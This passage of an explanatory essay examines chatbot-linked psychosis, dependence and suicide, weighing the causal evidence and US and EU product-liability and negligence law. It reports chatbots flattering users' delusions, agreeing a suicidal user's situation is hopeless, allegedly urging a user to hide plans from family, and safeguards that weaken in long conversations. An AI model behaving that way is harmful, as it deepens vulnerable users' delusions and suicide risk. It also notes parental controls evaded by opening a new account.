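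These are rates per conversation. One person in a delusional spiral might have 50 such conversations in a week, or a single very long one. The researchers saw each conversation separately and didn't know what happened to the user afterwards, so they consider their figures for actual distortion a lower bound. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That assumes its users resemble Claude's. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and less than 1% of those had some form of moderate or severe potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could therefore have a much higher rate.

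The accuracy of the ratings is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones, which matter most here.

### General and specific causation

General causation means that chatbots can cause a certain kind of harm, and specific causation means that a chatbot caused a particular person's harm. The first can be true without the second. For example, chatbots might be able to trigger mania even if a particular user's mania came from a drug, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some smokers would have developed it anyway.

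The evidence for general causation varies with the harm. Randomised trials have shown that a chatbot's design can produce an early component of emotional dependence. There is no comparable evidence for psychosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the reports so far "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". That conclusion is correct if the standard is proof, but chatbots still seem likely to make existing delusions worse, given the chat logs and the 18 Vanderbilt cases. There is much less evidence that they can make a healthy person psychotic.

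Population studies can inform a judgment about one person through the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. If the exposure really causes the difference, the share of exposed people's cases that it accounts for is:

(RR − 1) / RR

Heavy chatbot use accounts for less than 5% of psychosis cases among heavy users if the relative risk is 1.05, and for half if it is 2. So if all that is known about a man is that he was a heavy user and became psychotic, his chatbot use is more likely than not to be responsible only if heavy use more than doubles the risk. This calculation counts only additional cases and leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but did so sooner because of the chatbot. It also gives an average, and evidence about an individual can raise or lower the probability in his case.

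Evidence that a chatbot caused harm is often ambiguous. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical professional with no history of mania or psychosis who began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep. She stayed up another night using it to try to find out whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. Her earlier lack of sleep could have triggered psychosis on its own, but the conversation kept her awake for another night, so the two possible causes aren't independent. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another case report, concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors but not the main cause.

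To judge such a case, an expert would compare the dates of the symptoms with the dates of the conversations and check, as in Jonathan Gavalas's case, whether the user or the chatbot introduced the delusion. The expert would also want to know whether the patient improved after stopping use of the chatbot and relapsed after returning to it. But the improvement may have another cause, because patients often stop using a chatbot when they go into hospital, where they also receive medication and sleep.

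### Illness that leads to chatbot use

People who use chatbots heavily may be unwell for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. In reverse causation, the illness leads to the use, as when someone with mania writes to ChatGPT all night because they can't sleep. The review of adolescent mental health cites a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

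For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. On a 27-point symptom scale, they scored about one point higher than people who never used AI. The link held for personal use but not for work or school. Confiding in a chatbot may be bad for people, or unhappy people may be more likely to confide in one. The researchers say their results fit either explanation equally well.

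Confounding occurs when a third factor leads to both the chatbot use and the harm. The most important confounder here is existing illness, which can produce a large but misleading relative risk. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 users have bipolar disorder. In a given year, 10% of them have a serious episode, compared with 0.1% of the other users. Chatbots don't affect either rate, but 30% of the people with bipolar disorder are heavy users, compared with 10% of the others.

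| | Heavy users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| People with bipolar disorder | 300 | 700 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 89,100 |
| Expected episodes | 40 | 159 |
| Episodes per 1,000 people | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Heavy users can have more than twice the rate of episodes even if the chatbot harms nobody, provided more of them already had a psychiatric illness. Researchers can correct for this by comparing heavy and light users with the same diagnosis, but only if they know the diagnosis. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledged that earlier psychiatric illness could have affected their results. Many people who have a first episode in their twenties have no earlier diagnosis to adjust for.

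### Cases that become public and people who were helped

Press reports and lawsuits are a poor sample of what happens to users. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a review of 36 cases from the media, in which severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. Teenagers may be more vulnerable, but newspapers are also more likely to report a teenager's death than an adult's hospital stay. The New York Times investigation has a similar problem. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences, which were overwhelmingly negative, but clinicians with nothing to report had little reason to reply. One of the more useful accounts came from a forensic psychiatrist who included the total number of people she had evaluated. Of about 30 people she saw over violent felony charges in a year, two had delusions that a chatbot had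 intensified.

Lawyers select cases too. Calvert says numerous law firms are setting up practices for AI suicide cases, and quotes one that invites people harmed by chatbots to get in touch. This can increase the number of lawsuits even if injuries don't increase. A firm will also prefer clients with a sympathetic history and damaging chat logs, and then quote the worst lines. OpenAI objects that the Raines' complaint uses "selective portions" of their son's chats, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

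Counting lawsuits can also miss cases, because some families choose not to sue, as Sophie Rottenberg's did, and others may never open the chat logs or may be unable to. The number of people harmed could therefore be higher than the number of lawsuits, or lower if enough claims turn out to be wrong.

The people whom chatbots helped are even harder to count, because someone who feels better after a conversation has no reason to call a lawyer or a reporter, and a suicide that didn't happen leaves no record. Between 24% and 48.7% of users turn to these chatbots for their mental health, according to surveys cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*.

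A study that found no overall increase in suicide among chatbot users would not prove that chatbots never cause suicide. Suppose a chatbot led to 300 suicides in a year and prevented 400. The suicide rate would fall, and banning the chatbot would lead to more deaths. But the chatbot would still have caused 300 deaths, and the company might have been able to avoid many of them without losing the benefit.

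### Studies that could settle general causation

The best test for delusions, a randomised trial of an extra safeguard, would also work for other harms if it were large enough. Companies often release new features to some users before others. If a company randomly chose which users got a safeguard first, it could compare hospital admissions and deaths in the two groups until everyone had it. If a less sycophantic model led to fewer psychotic episodes, the older model must have been causing some episodes or failing to prevent them. Adding a group with no chatbot to the trial could distinguish between these explanations.

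Only a large company could run such a trial, because the outcomes are rare. Suppose a safeguard reduced suicides by a fifth, from 14 to 11.2 per 100,000 people a year. Researchers would need to follow about 2.5 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university could not follow that many users, but they would make up less than a tenth of ChatGPT's US audience. A trial limited to people at high risk could be much smaller.

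If a trial isn't possible, researchers could follow a large group of people who are well at the start, record their chatbot use and see who becomes ill. They could also compare each patient's use in the weeks before an episode with their use at other times. This second comparison removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as family history, but not the effect of a mania already building. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The study should help establish whether the symptoms or the conversations came first. But like the chat-log studies of delusional spirals, it can't show how often the same kind of conversation leaves a user unharmed.

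The companies hold the information needed for that comparison. They know how many users had long, sycophantic or suicidal conversations and then kept using the chatbot normally. They also know which model version each person used, whether memory was on, which messages their safety software flagged and what their own product experiments found. Patients can donate their own logs, but not those of the millions of people who never became patients.

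The companies mostly lack data on what happens to their users. A user who stops chatting may have died, recovered or switched to another chatbot. Hospital records and death registers contain that information, so an independent body would have to link them to the chat records under strict privacy rules. There is a limited precedent for sharing the chat data. For an evaluation published in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the research organisation Transluce anonymised information about how real users talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health. Transluce used it to make its simulated conversations more realistic, and the work didn't involve patient records.

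## Whether a chatbot is a product and what makes it defective

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot caused an injury must also show that a legal rule makes the company liable. The most favourable rule for plaintiffs is strict product liability, which requires a defect but no carelessness. Suppose a company tests a chatbot as thoroughly as a careful competitor would but misses a flaw that injures a user. The user would probably lose a negligence claim, because the company took reasonable care, but could still win under strict liability. Strict liability applies only to products, so a court must first decide whether a chatbot is a product, a service or a collection of ideas.

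If a chatbot counts as a product, other rules also apply. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of lecture slides, describes product liability as a well-developed body of law that some would call "highly punitive". Companies that supplied parts can be liable, as well as the one that sold the finished product. In California, the company may also have to prove that a design's benefits outweighed its risks.

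### Ideas in a book and features on a platform

The leading case on whether ideas are products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 1991. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants after eating them. The court held that the book's paper and binding were a product but the information in it was not. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them.

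The judges in *Winter* treated aeronautical charts differently from books, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. In an earlier California case, an airport chart had omitted the highest land nearby, and the appeal court allowed a strict liability claim over a crash. The *Winter* judges added in passing that software might resemble a chart if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. Someone who asks a chatbot about Stoicism is using it like a book, but someone who relies on its software to recognise a suicidal crisis is using it more like a chart.

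In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court issued California's most detailed ruling on online platforms, in the *Social Media Cases*. The plaintiffs claimed that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted children. Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but allowed a negligence claim and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the dangers.

Kuhl started from the purpose of product liability, which judges developed because buyers of mass-produced goods had no contract with the manufacturer and could seldom show what had gone wrong in the factory. Social media users deal directly with the company, and an algorithm adapts what each of them sees, so they don't all receive the same thing. They also want different things from it: a grandmother may only want to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business wants customers. Kuhl thought the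 tests for a defective design couldn't work without one clear function to judge. The plaintiffs mainly complained that the companies had deliberately kept children online, so she thought the court should examine the companies' conduct.

Most of this reasoning applies even more strongly to ChatGPT, which writes a new reply to every message and whose users want anything from a recipe to comfort after a death. But part of it favours plaintiffs who allege that the sycophancy was unintended. Kuhl regarded the addictive features as intended, so she saw no need for strict liability, a rule meant for defects that nobody anticipated. Unintended sycophancy is more like a hidden flaw in a mass-produced bottle. Alleging that OpenAI chose sycophancy to keep people talking strengthens the argument for punitive damages but, under Kuhl's reasoning, weakens the one for strict liability.

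Other judges have taken different approaches. The federal judge in a parallel set of social media cases considered each feature separately instead of classifying whole platforms. In San Diego, Judge Marcella McLaughlin held in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a tentative ruling on the Uber app, that the plaintiffs only had to allege that the app was a product for their claim to survive a demurrer. Kuhl's method seems sounder on this point, because California treats product status as a question of law, which a plaintiff's choice of words shouldn't settle. But as McLaughlin noted, a written ruling by a California trial court is not a precedent, so neither her decision nor Kuhl's binds the judge in the ChatGPT cases.

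Failing to have the platforms treated as products also hurt the social media plaintiffs less than it might have. The March 2026 Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google came from the cases that Kuhl had allowed to continue on negligence claims.

### What the judge decided in Garcia

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled more favourably for plaintiffs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), letting most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's death continue. In the table of results for the main claims, "continued" means only that the law would offer a remedy if Garcia could prove her allegations.

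| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Continued | The app is a product so far as the claims concern its design |
| Failure to warn | Continued | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers |
| Negligence | Continued | Releasing the app allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Negligence through breach of a statute on sexual conduct online | Continued | Neither side had properly argued whether the role-play broke the statute |
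| Deceptive trade practices | Continued | Personas allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Continued | The company allegedly profited from the boy's fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was aimed at the son while his mother was absent |

Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied computing services without which Character.AI could not have existed. Conway held that this could make Google liable both as a component maker and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. A company that supplies a model or custom computing services to a chatbot maker might therefore face a claim even if it never dealt with the user.

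Conway began with the rule that ideas, images and words are generally not products. She then relied on a Florida case in which the ride-hailing company Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver and caused a crash. The injured person objected to how the app worked rather than to any idea in it, and the court treated the app as a product. Conway applied the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

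Garcia's complaint challenged both the chatbot's content and the app's design. The allegations about content concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Garcia also objected that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave personas human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent material. Conway classed these as design choices and held that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

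That last step is the weakest part of the order, because almost any harmful content is possible only because of some design choice. The mushroom book contained an error because nobody had checked the text well enough, yet the judges in *Winter* didn't treat the lack of a fact-checker as a product defect. The distinction works better if the plaintiff must name a feature the company could change and show that the feature made the injury more likely.

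Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. In her order, she held that the app was a product for claims about its design, although Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats product status as still open. She made no finding that the app had any of the alleged defects, and the case settled before anyone could prove them. She was also applying Florida law, so a California judge may find her reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

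### Age checks, memory, flattery and a harmful sentence

A missing age check is clearly a design issue, because a company can add one without changing what the chatbot tells adults, and the check works the same way whatever the conversation is about. Garcia alleged that Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. To win on this point, she would still have needed to show that a working age check would have kept her son out.

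Persistent memory is also fairly easy to classify, because the company can switch it off or limit what it stores without changing the model. The plaintiffs' memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists memory first among the features that allegedly fostered dependence, describing it as having "stockpiled intimate personal details". Causation is harder to prove, because the trials described earlier found only weak evidence that memory increases attachment. A chat log showing that a stored note brought a delusion into a new conversation would be stronger evidence.

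Flattery is harder to classify because it consists entirely of words. A company might argue that agreement is an opinion, and that a chatbot that praises a user's theory is no more a product than a book that does so. But Conway counted human mannerisms as design, including words such as "Uhm". Flattery is also a general tendency to side with users whatever they believe, not a particular idea. Engineers can measure and reduce this tendency without choosing which views the chatbot should support. Flattery should therefore count as design if the plaintiff objects to the general tendency rather than to one compliment.

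A single harmful sentence, such as the approving answer Mathias Habib allegedly received when he asked whether to die, looks most like an idea. A claim that the sentence itself was defective would probably fail under Conway's distinction. A claim that the software lacked a filter to stop such answers might succeed on the same evidence and for the same injury. Anderson Kill, a law firm, identifies the lack of effective content safeguards as the alleged design defect in the Raines' suit.

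A 2014 California appeal gives this second version some support. In *Hardin v. PDX*, a woman went blind after taking a drug whose leaflet lacked an important warning. Software had let the pharmacy shorten the leaflet. The software company argued that information is not a product, but she was suing over the feature that shortened the text, and the court let her case proceed. Kuhl pointed out that the judges never held the software to be a product. She also thought a simple feature that treats everyone alike was easier to regard as a product than an algorithm that adapts to each user.

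### California's two tests of a defective design

If a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff must show that its design was defective. California has two tests, and a plaintiff can use either or both. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. Because the test includes foreseeable misuse, a company can't avoid the test just by forbidding something many users will obviously do. OpenAI has blamed Adam Raine's death on his "improper use" of ChatGPT, according to TechSpot.

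Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff must show that the design was a cause of the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. This test is easier for plaintiffs than the rule in the many states that require them to prove a safer alternative existed.

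In *Soule v. General Motors*, a 1994 case about a car, the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where jurors can conclude from everyday experience that a design falls below minimum safety assumptions. Jurors can decide on their own that a car shouldn't explode at a red light, but they need an engineer's help to judge how a wheel should behave in a particular kind of crash.

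### A safeguard that weakens in long conversations

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she is thinking about suicide. It responds kindly and gives her the number of a crisis line. After 350 more messages, she expresses the same thought in similar words, and this time the chatbot agrees that her situation is hopeless. She attempts suicide, survives, and sues. Assume that a court has accepted that the chatbot is a product.

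Under the consumer expectations test, the student's lawyer would argue that nobody expects a safety feature to wear off during use, just as nobody expects a seat belt to loosen on a long drive. Kuhl's objection that users want many different things is weaker here, because people who want recipes and people who want company both expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide. The company would reply that jurors have no everyday experience of how language models handle long conversations and need experts to explain it. The student has the better argument if the test is about what the chatbot did, since a juror can judge the two replies without knowing how the model works. If her case depends on how well any chatbot can be expected to perform, the judge would probably tell the jury to apply the risk-benefit test.

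That test requires evidence about causation and alternatives. The most useful measurement comes from *DelusionEval*, in which 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The long conversation therefore made a failure about 1.37 times as likely. The formula for relative risk gives the share of failures in long conversations that the extra length accounts for:

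(1.37 − 1) / 1.37 ≈ 27%

On these figures alone, a failure late in a conversation would probably have happened in a short one too. But the student's own log is better evidence, because it shows that the chatbot responded properly on Monday evening. She could also define the defect as the whole 41.1% failure rate rather than the increase. Either way, she must show that a better reply would probably have prevented her attempt.

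The company would then have to justify its design. One alternative is a second model that independently checks long conversations. Suppose that a million conversations a week reach 200 messages and that 1% of them involve a suicidal user. If the checker detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it flags 9,000 users who are suicidal and 19,800 who aren't, so more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. False alarms matter little if the company responds only by adding a crisis line number and a gentler reply, but they matter a great deal if it ends the conversation or sends someone to the user's home. The company would therefore have trouble defending a design with no check, though it could more easily defend a decision not to call the police after every alarm.

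National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises the further difficulty that nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But a plaintiff may not have to find the cause of a single reply. An expert can test two designs on the same thousand conversations and count the failures, just as a crash laboratory can compare two bumpers without explaining how every piece of metal bent.

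### Failure to warn

A reasonably designed product can still be defective if the company didn't warn people about its dangers. In California, the plaintiff must show that the company knew of the risk or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The plaintiff must also show that the danger was substantial, that ordinary users wouldn't have recognised it, and that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the injury. The knowledge requirement makes this form of strict liability resemble negligence.

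OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it can hardly deny that it knew of the weakness when later injuries occurred. For earlier injuries, such as Adam Raine's death that April, the plaintiffs would need internal tests or published research to show that the weakness was knowable. The statement probably wasn't an adequate warning, because few ChatGPT users read the company's blog.

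A warning also has to reach someone who would act on it. Conway explained that in Florida, a plaintiff who never reads the label, or who already knows the danger, can't blame the harm on a missing warning. The defendants wanted Garcia to show that she usually read warnings or used parental restrictions, but Conway didn't require this at such an early stage. A parent who says she would have taken the app away has a plausible case. Zane Shamblin was an adult, so his parents couldn't have taken ChatGPT away from him, and he might have ignored a warning himself. Warnings also did not prevent every delusional spiral in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, so they can't fully replace a better design.

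### Later safeguards as evidence of a safer design

Since 2025, OpenAI and Character.AI have made changes that plaintiffs can present as safer designs, but the rules of evidence limit this argument. In a negligence case, California doesn't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an injury to prove carelessness, because companies might otherwise delay them. The state's supreme court held in 1974 that this ban doesn't apply to strict liability, so whether a chatbot counts as a product can determine whether a jury in California's state courts hears about the changes. In federal court, where Jonathan Gavalas's father is suing Google, the ban covers product defects too, although a plaintiff may mention a later change if the company denies that it was feasible.

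OpenAI changed how ChatGPT replies when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In its own tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 also mostly did better than GPT-4o in the independent tests of delusional conversations described earlier. In October 2025, however, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged that 63 of GPT-5's replies to 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs were harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. Chance could explain that difference. The group also tested the models through the interface for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

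Retiring GPT-4o removed the riskier model, but it is a less useful example of a safer design. A jury would want to know whether OpenAI could have made GPT-4o safer while keeping what people valued in it. The protests show that some users lost something important to them, which counts against the retirement in the risk-benefit test. No published study has measured whether fewer people were harmed after it.

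OpenAI's parental controls let parents restrict how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive alerts, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested the controls soon after their launch and got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. An alert about a conversation on self-harm took about a day to arrive, which may be too long for a teenager in a crisis, though one journalist's test can't show how often the controls fail. Eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get around, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

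Age prediction doesn't depend on parents. In January 2026, OpenAI began using account details and patterns of use to estimate whether a user is under 18, and applying stricter settings if so. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. If that rate is typical, the system protects roughly seven in eight teenagers, which is much better than asking users for their date of birth but still leaves many unprotected. Most of the people whose deaths have led to lawsuits were adults, whom the system does nothing to protect.

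Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the most complete safeguard for teenagers whom the company correctly identifies as minors, because it prevents the conversations that could harm them. It also takes away whatever comfort or fun other teenagers got from the service. The ban's effect depends on how accurate the age check is, and a fair measurement would also have to count teenagers who moved to a less careful competitor.

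These changes help a plaintiff less if they came after the harm. GPT-5 came out after Raine and Shamblin had died, so OpenAI can argue that it wasn't a feasible alternative. The Raines have better examples in measures that OpenAI allegedly already had. The company could have acted on the flags that its monitoring software allegedly raised. Bloomberg Law also reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The comparison suggests that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but it doesn't prove that a complete block would have been safer, because deciding how to respond to a suicidal child is harder than blocking a song lyric.

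### OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated California cases, according to National Law Review. Courts have usually treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, cites this as a reason to doubt that strict liability will apply to language models. Users never receive a copy of ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's computers and changes without any action on their part. It responds to each person's needs, as a tutor or an adviser does.

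A tutor exercises judgment about one pupil, but OpenAI releases the same model to hundreds of millions of people. If the model has a dangerous tendency, all of them are exposed to it, and they can't inspect the model themselves. Judges gave these reasons, among others, for making manufacturers strictly liable. Plaintiffs can also point out that technology companies often call their software a product, but Judge Kuhl gave that argument no weight because a company's vocabulary doesn't decide the legal question.

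The judge in the coordinated cases could follow Kuhl and leave the plaintiffs with only their negligence claims, or follow Conway and allow product liability claims about particular features. A feature-by-feature approach seems to suit chatbots best, because age checks, memory and crisis detection work similarly for every user even though the conversations differ. The court would also not have to decide whether every sentence ChatGPT writes is part of a product.

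These cases do not appear to have produced a ruling on the question yet. The February 2026 order that grouped them stopped all challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) still listed product status and the test for a defect among the unsettled questions. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, but that dispute concerned a parallel case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found no decision by late October holding any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

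### The new European rules

The European Union has settled much of this argument by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on the supplier's own computers, so a company can't avoid strict liability in Europe by calling its chatbot an online service. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

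The directive still distinguishes products from ideas, however, and its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's highest court held that bad advice in a column didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot company may argue that a harmful reply is also only information. The injured user can answer that the software generated the reply, whereas a newspaper only carries what somebody wrote.

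The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A psychotic episode or a depressive illness could qualify if there is medical evidence of it. Sadness at losing a favourite chatbot would not qualify. Emotional dependence alone would not either, because it isn't a recognised diagnosis, but someone whose dependence led to a depressive illness could claim for the illness.

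A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning. This test resembles California's consumer expectations test, except that it doesn't exclude technically complicated designs. The later release of a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a claimant couldn't rely on GPT-5 alone to show that GPT-4o was defective.

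Claimants also get help proving their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence.

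The rules on updates matter most for chatbots, which change every few months. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after it sold the product, but it is liable if the defect comes from an update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. The preamble also treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if an update in 2027 substantially modified it, though its maker and an injured user may well disagree about whether it did.

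## Duty of care and responsibility for what a user does

A plaintiff can sue for negligence even if a court decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, because negligence concerns the company's conduct. Most plaintiffs therefore plead it alongside product liability. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, Adam Raine's parents plead negligence twice, once over ChatGPT's design and once over the lack of a warning. In most of the fatal cases, however, the user took the final action that led to the death, and the companies deny responsibility for that action.

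### The four premises of a negligence claim

A plaintiff claiming negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage (an injury of a kind for which the law awards money). The claim fails if the company defeats any one of these.

California requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others, but it doesn't generally require anyone to rescue a stranger. A chatbot company can argue that it has no duty to rescue a suicidal user because the user's danger comes from illness. Plaintiffs reply that the chatbot increased the danger, and they can cite *Weirum v. RKO General*, a 1975 case about a Los Angeles radio station that offered cash to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him killed another motorist by forcing him off the road. The state's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the risk, even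 though the teenagers were driving. A company whose software misses a suicidal message resembles a bystander who fails to rescue a stranger, but a company whose chatbot urges a user to hide his plans from his family is closer to the radio station.

On breach, the standard is reasonable care, not success. A company can say that any system answering billions of messages will sometimes fail, and that its safeguards matched those of its competitors. But common practice isn't always reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that could receive storm warnings, although few owners supplied them. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A precaution is required if

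B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a person can review a conversation flagged as high-risk for $20, that one review in 10,000 prevents a death, and that the loss is $10 million. Each review is then worth $1,000 on average, 50 times its cost. The company could object that B should include the privacy of the other 9,999 users, some of whom may stop confiding in anyone. That is a real cost, but it would have to exceed $980 per review to change the answer.

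To count as a cause, the breach must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, a test for which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites two California cases. The breach doesn't have to be the only or main cause. But in one of those cases, *Bromme v. Pavitt*, a man whose wife had died of cancer could not recover damages for a late diagnosis if she would probably have died even with good care. A chatbot company can similarly argue that a user who was already suicidal would have died anyway.

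Earlier suicidal thoughts alone only weakly support that argument. About one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, while about 14 people in 100,000 die by it, so fewer than one in 300 of those who consider it die by suicide that year. The argument is stronger if the user had already made a plan or attempted suicide before using the chatbot.

Damage is obvious when someone has died or been hospitalized, but harder to prove for a user like Allan Brooks, who lost three weeks to a false belief. Courts limit claims for distress alone, because otherwise every upsetting conversation could lead to a lawsuit. California allows them without a physical injury if the distress is serious and the defendant owed the plaintiff a direct duty. A diagnosis, a hospital bill or lost wages would make such a claim much easier to prove. Parents can recover damages for the loss of a child's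 company and support, but usually not for the shock of reading the chat logs later.

### When a suicide breaks the chain of causation

Even if a breach contributed to a death, a court may decide the connection is too remote for liability. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between earlier carelessness and the death. If a careless driver injured a woman who became depressed and took her own life a year later, the driver was liable for her injuries but not her death.

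The rule assumes that the person made a free choice, and courts make an exception when a defendant's negligence caused a mental illness that took that freedom away. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a negligent defendant could be liable for causing an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person could still understand and control the act. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness, which could bring his death within this exception. They would need expert evidence, and OpenAI could cite any message in which he seemed calm and deliberate. But calmness doesn't prove that a choice was free, because people can plan carefully while severely depressed.

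*Tate* also created an exception for intentional wrongs. The widow alleged that the defendant had deliberately threatened and accused her husband until he killed himself. The court held that she could sue if this conduct was a substantial factor in his death, and that the defendant could not argue that the suicide broke the chain of causation. A chatbot case would be difficult to fit into this exception, because the exception depends on what people at the company intended or knowingly disregarded.

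A hospital or psychiatrist can also be liable for failing to prevent a patient's suicide, since preventing it was part of the job. Plaintiffs can extend this exception by arguing that if a company was careless because its chatbot encouraged suicidal people, the risk of suicide is what made its conduct careless, so a suicide should not excuse it. This argument is persuasive when the chatbot actively encouraged the user. If the chatbot only failed to recognise a warning, the company can still say that it never took on a hospital's job.

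### Pastors, psychiatrists and chatbots

The leading California decision on who has a duty to prevent a suicide is the state Supreme Court's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a large church in Los Angeles County, died by suicide in April 1979. He had survived an attempt three weeks earlier and told two pastors in hospital that he was sorry it had failed. The pastors did not tell the hospital staff. Nally's parents sued the church and four pastors for failing to prevent his death.

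The court held that pastors and other counsellors who aren't licensed therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. Its earlier decisions had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only when there was a special relationship, as between a hospital and a suicidal inpatient. Knowing about the danger was not enough to create such a relationship. The court also called the connection between the pastors' conduct and Nally's death "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally after his suicide attempt, many of them at the pastors' suggestion, and his parents had refused to have him admitted to a psychiatric hospital.

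The judges feared that a duty to refer would discourage free and religious counselling, and that suicidal people might stop confiding in anyone if they expected to end up in a psychiatric ward. The concern about free counselling barely applies to a company that sells subscriptions, and the concern about religious counselling does not apply at all. But people who use chatbots because they fear being reported might well stop talking about suicide if every mention led to a call to the police.

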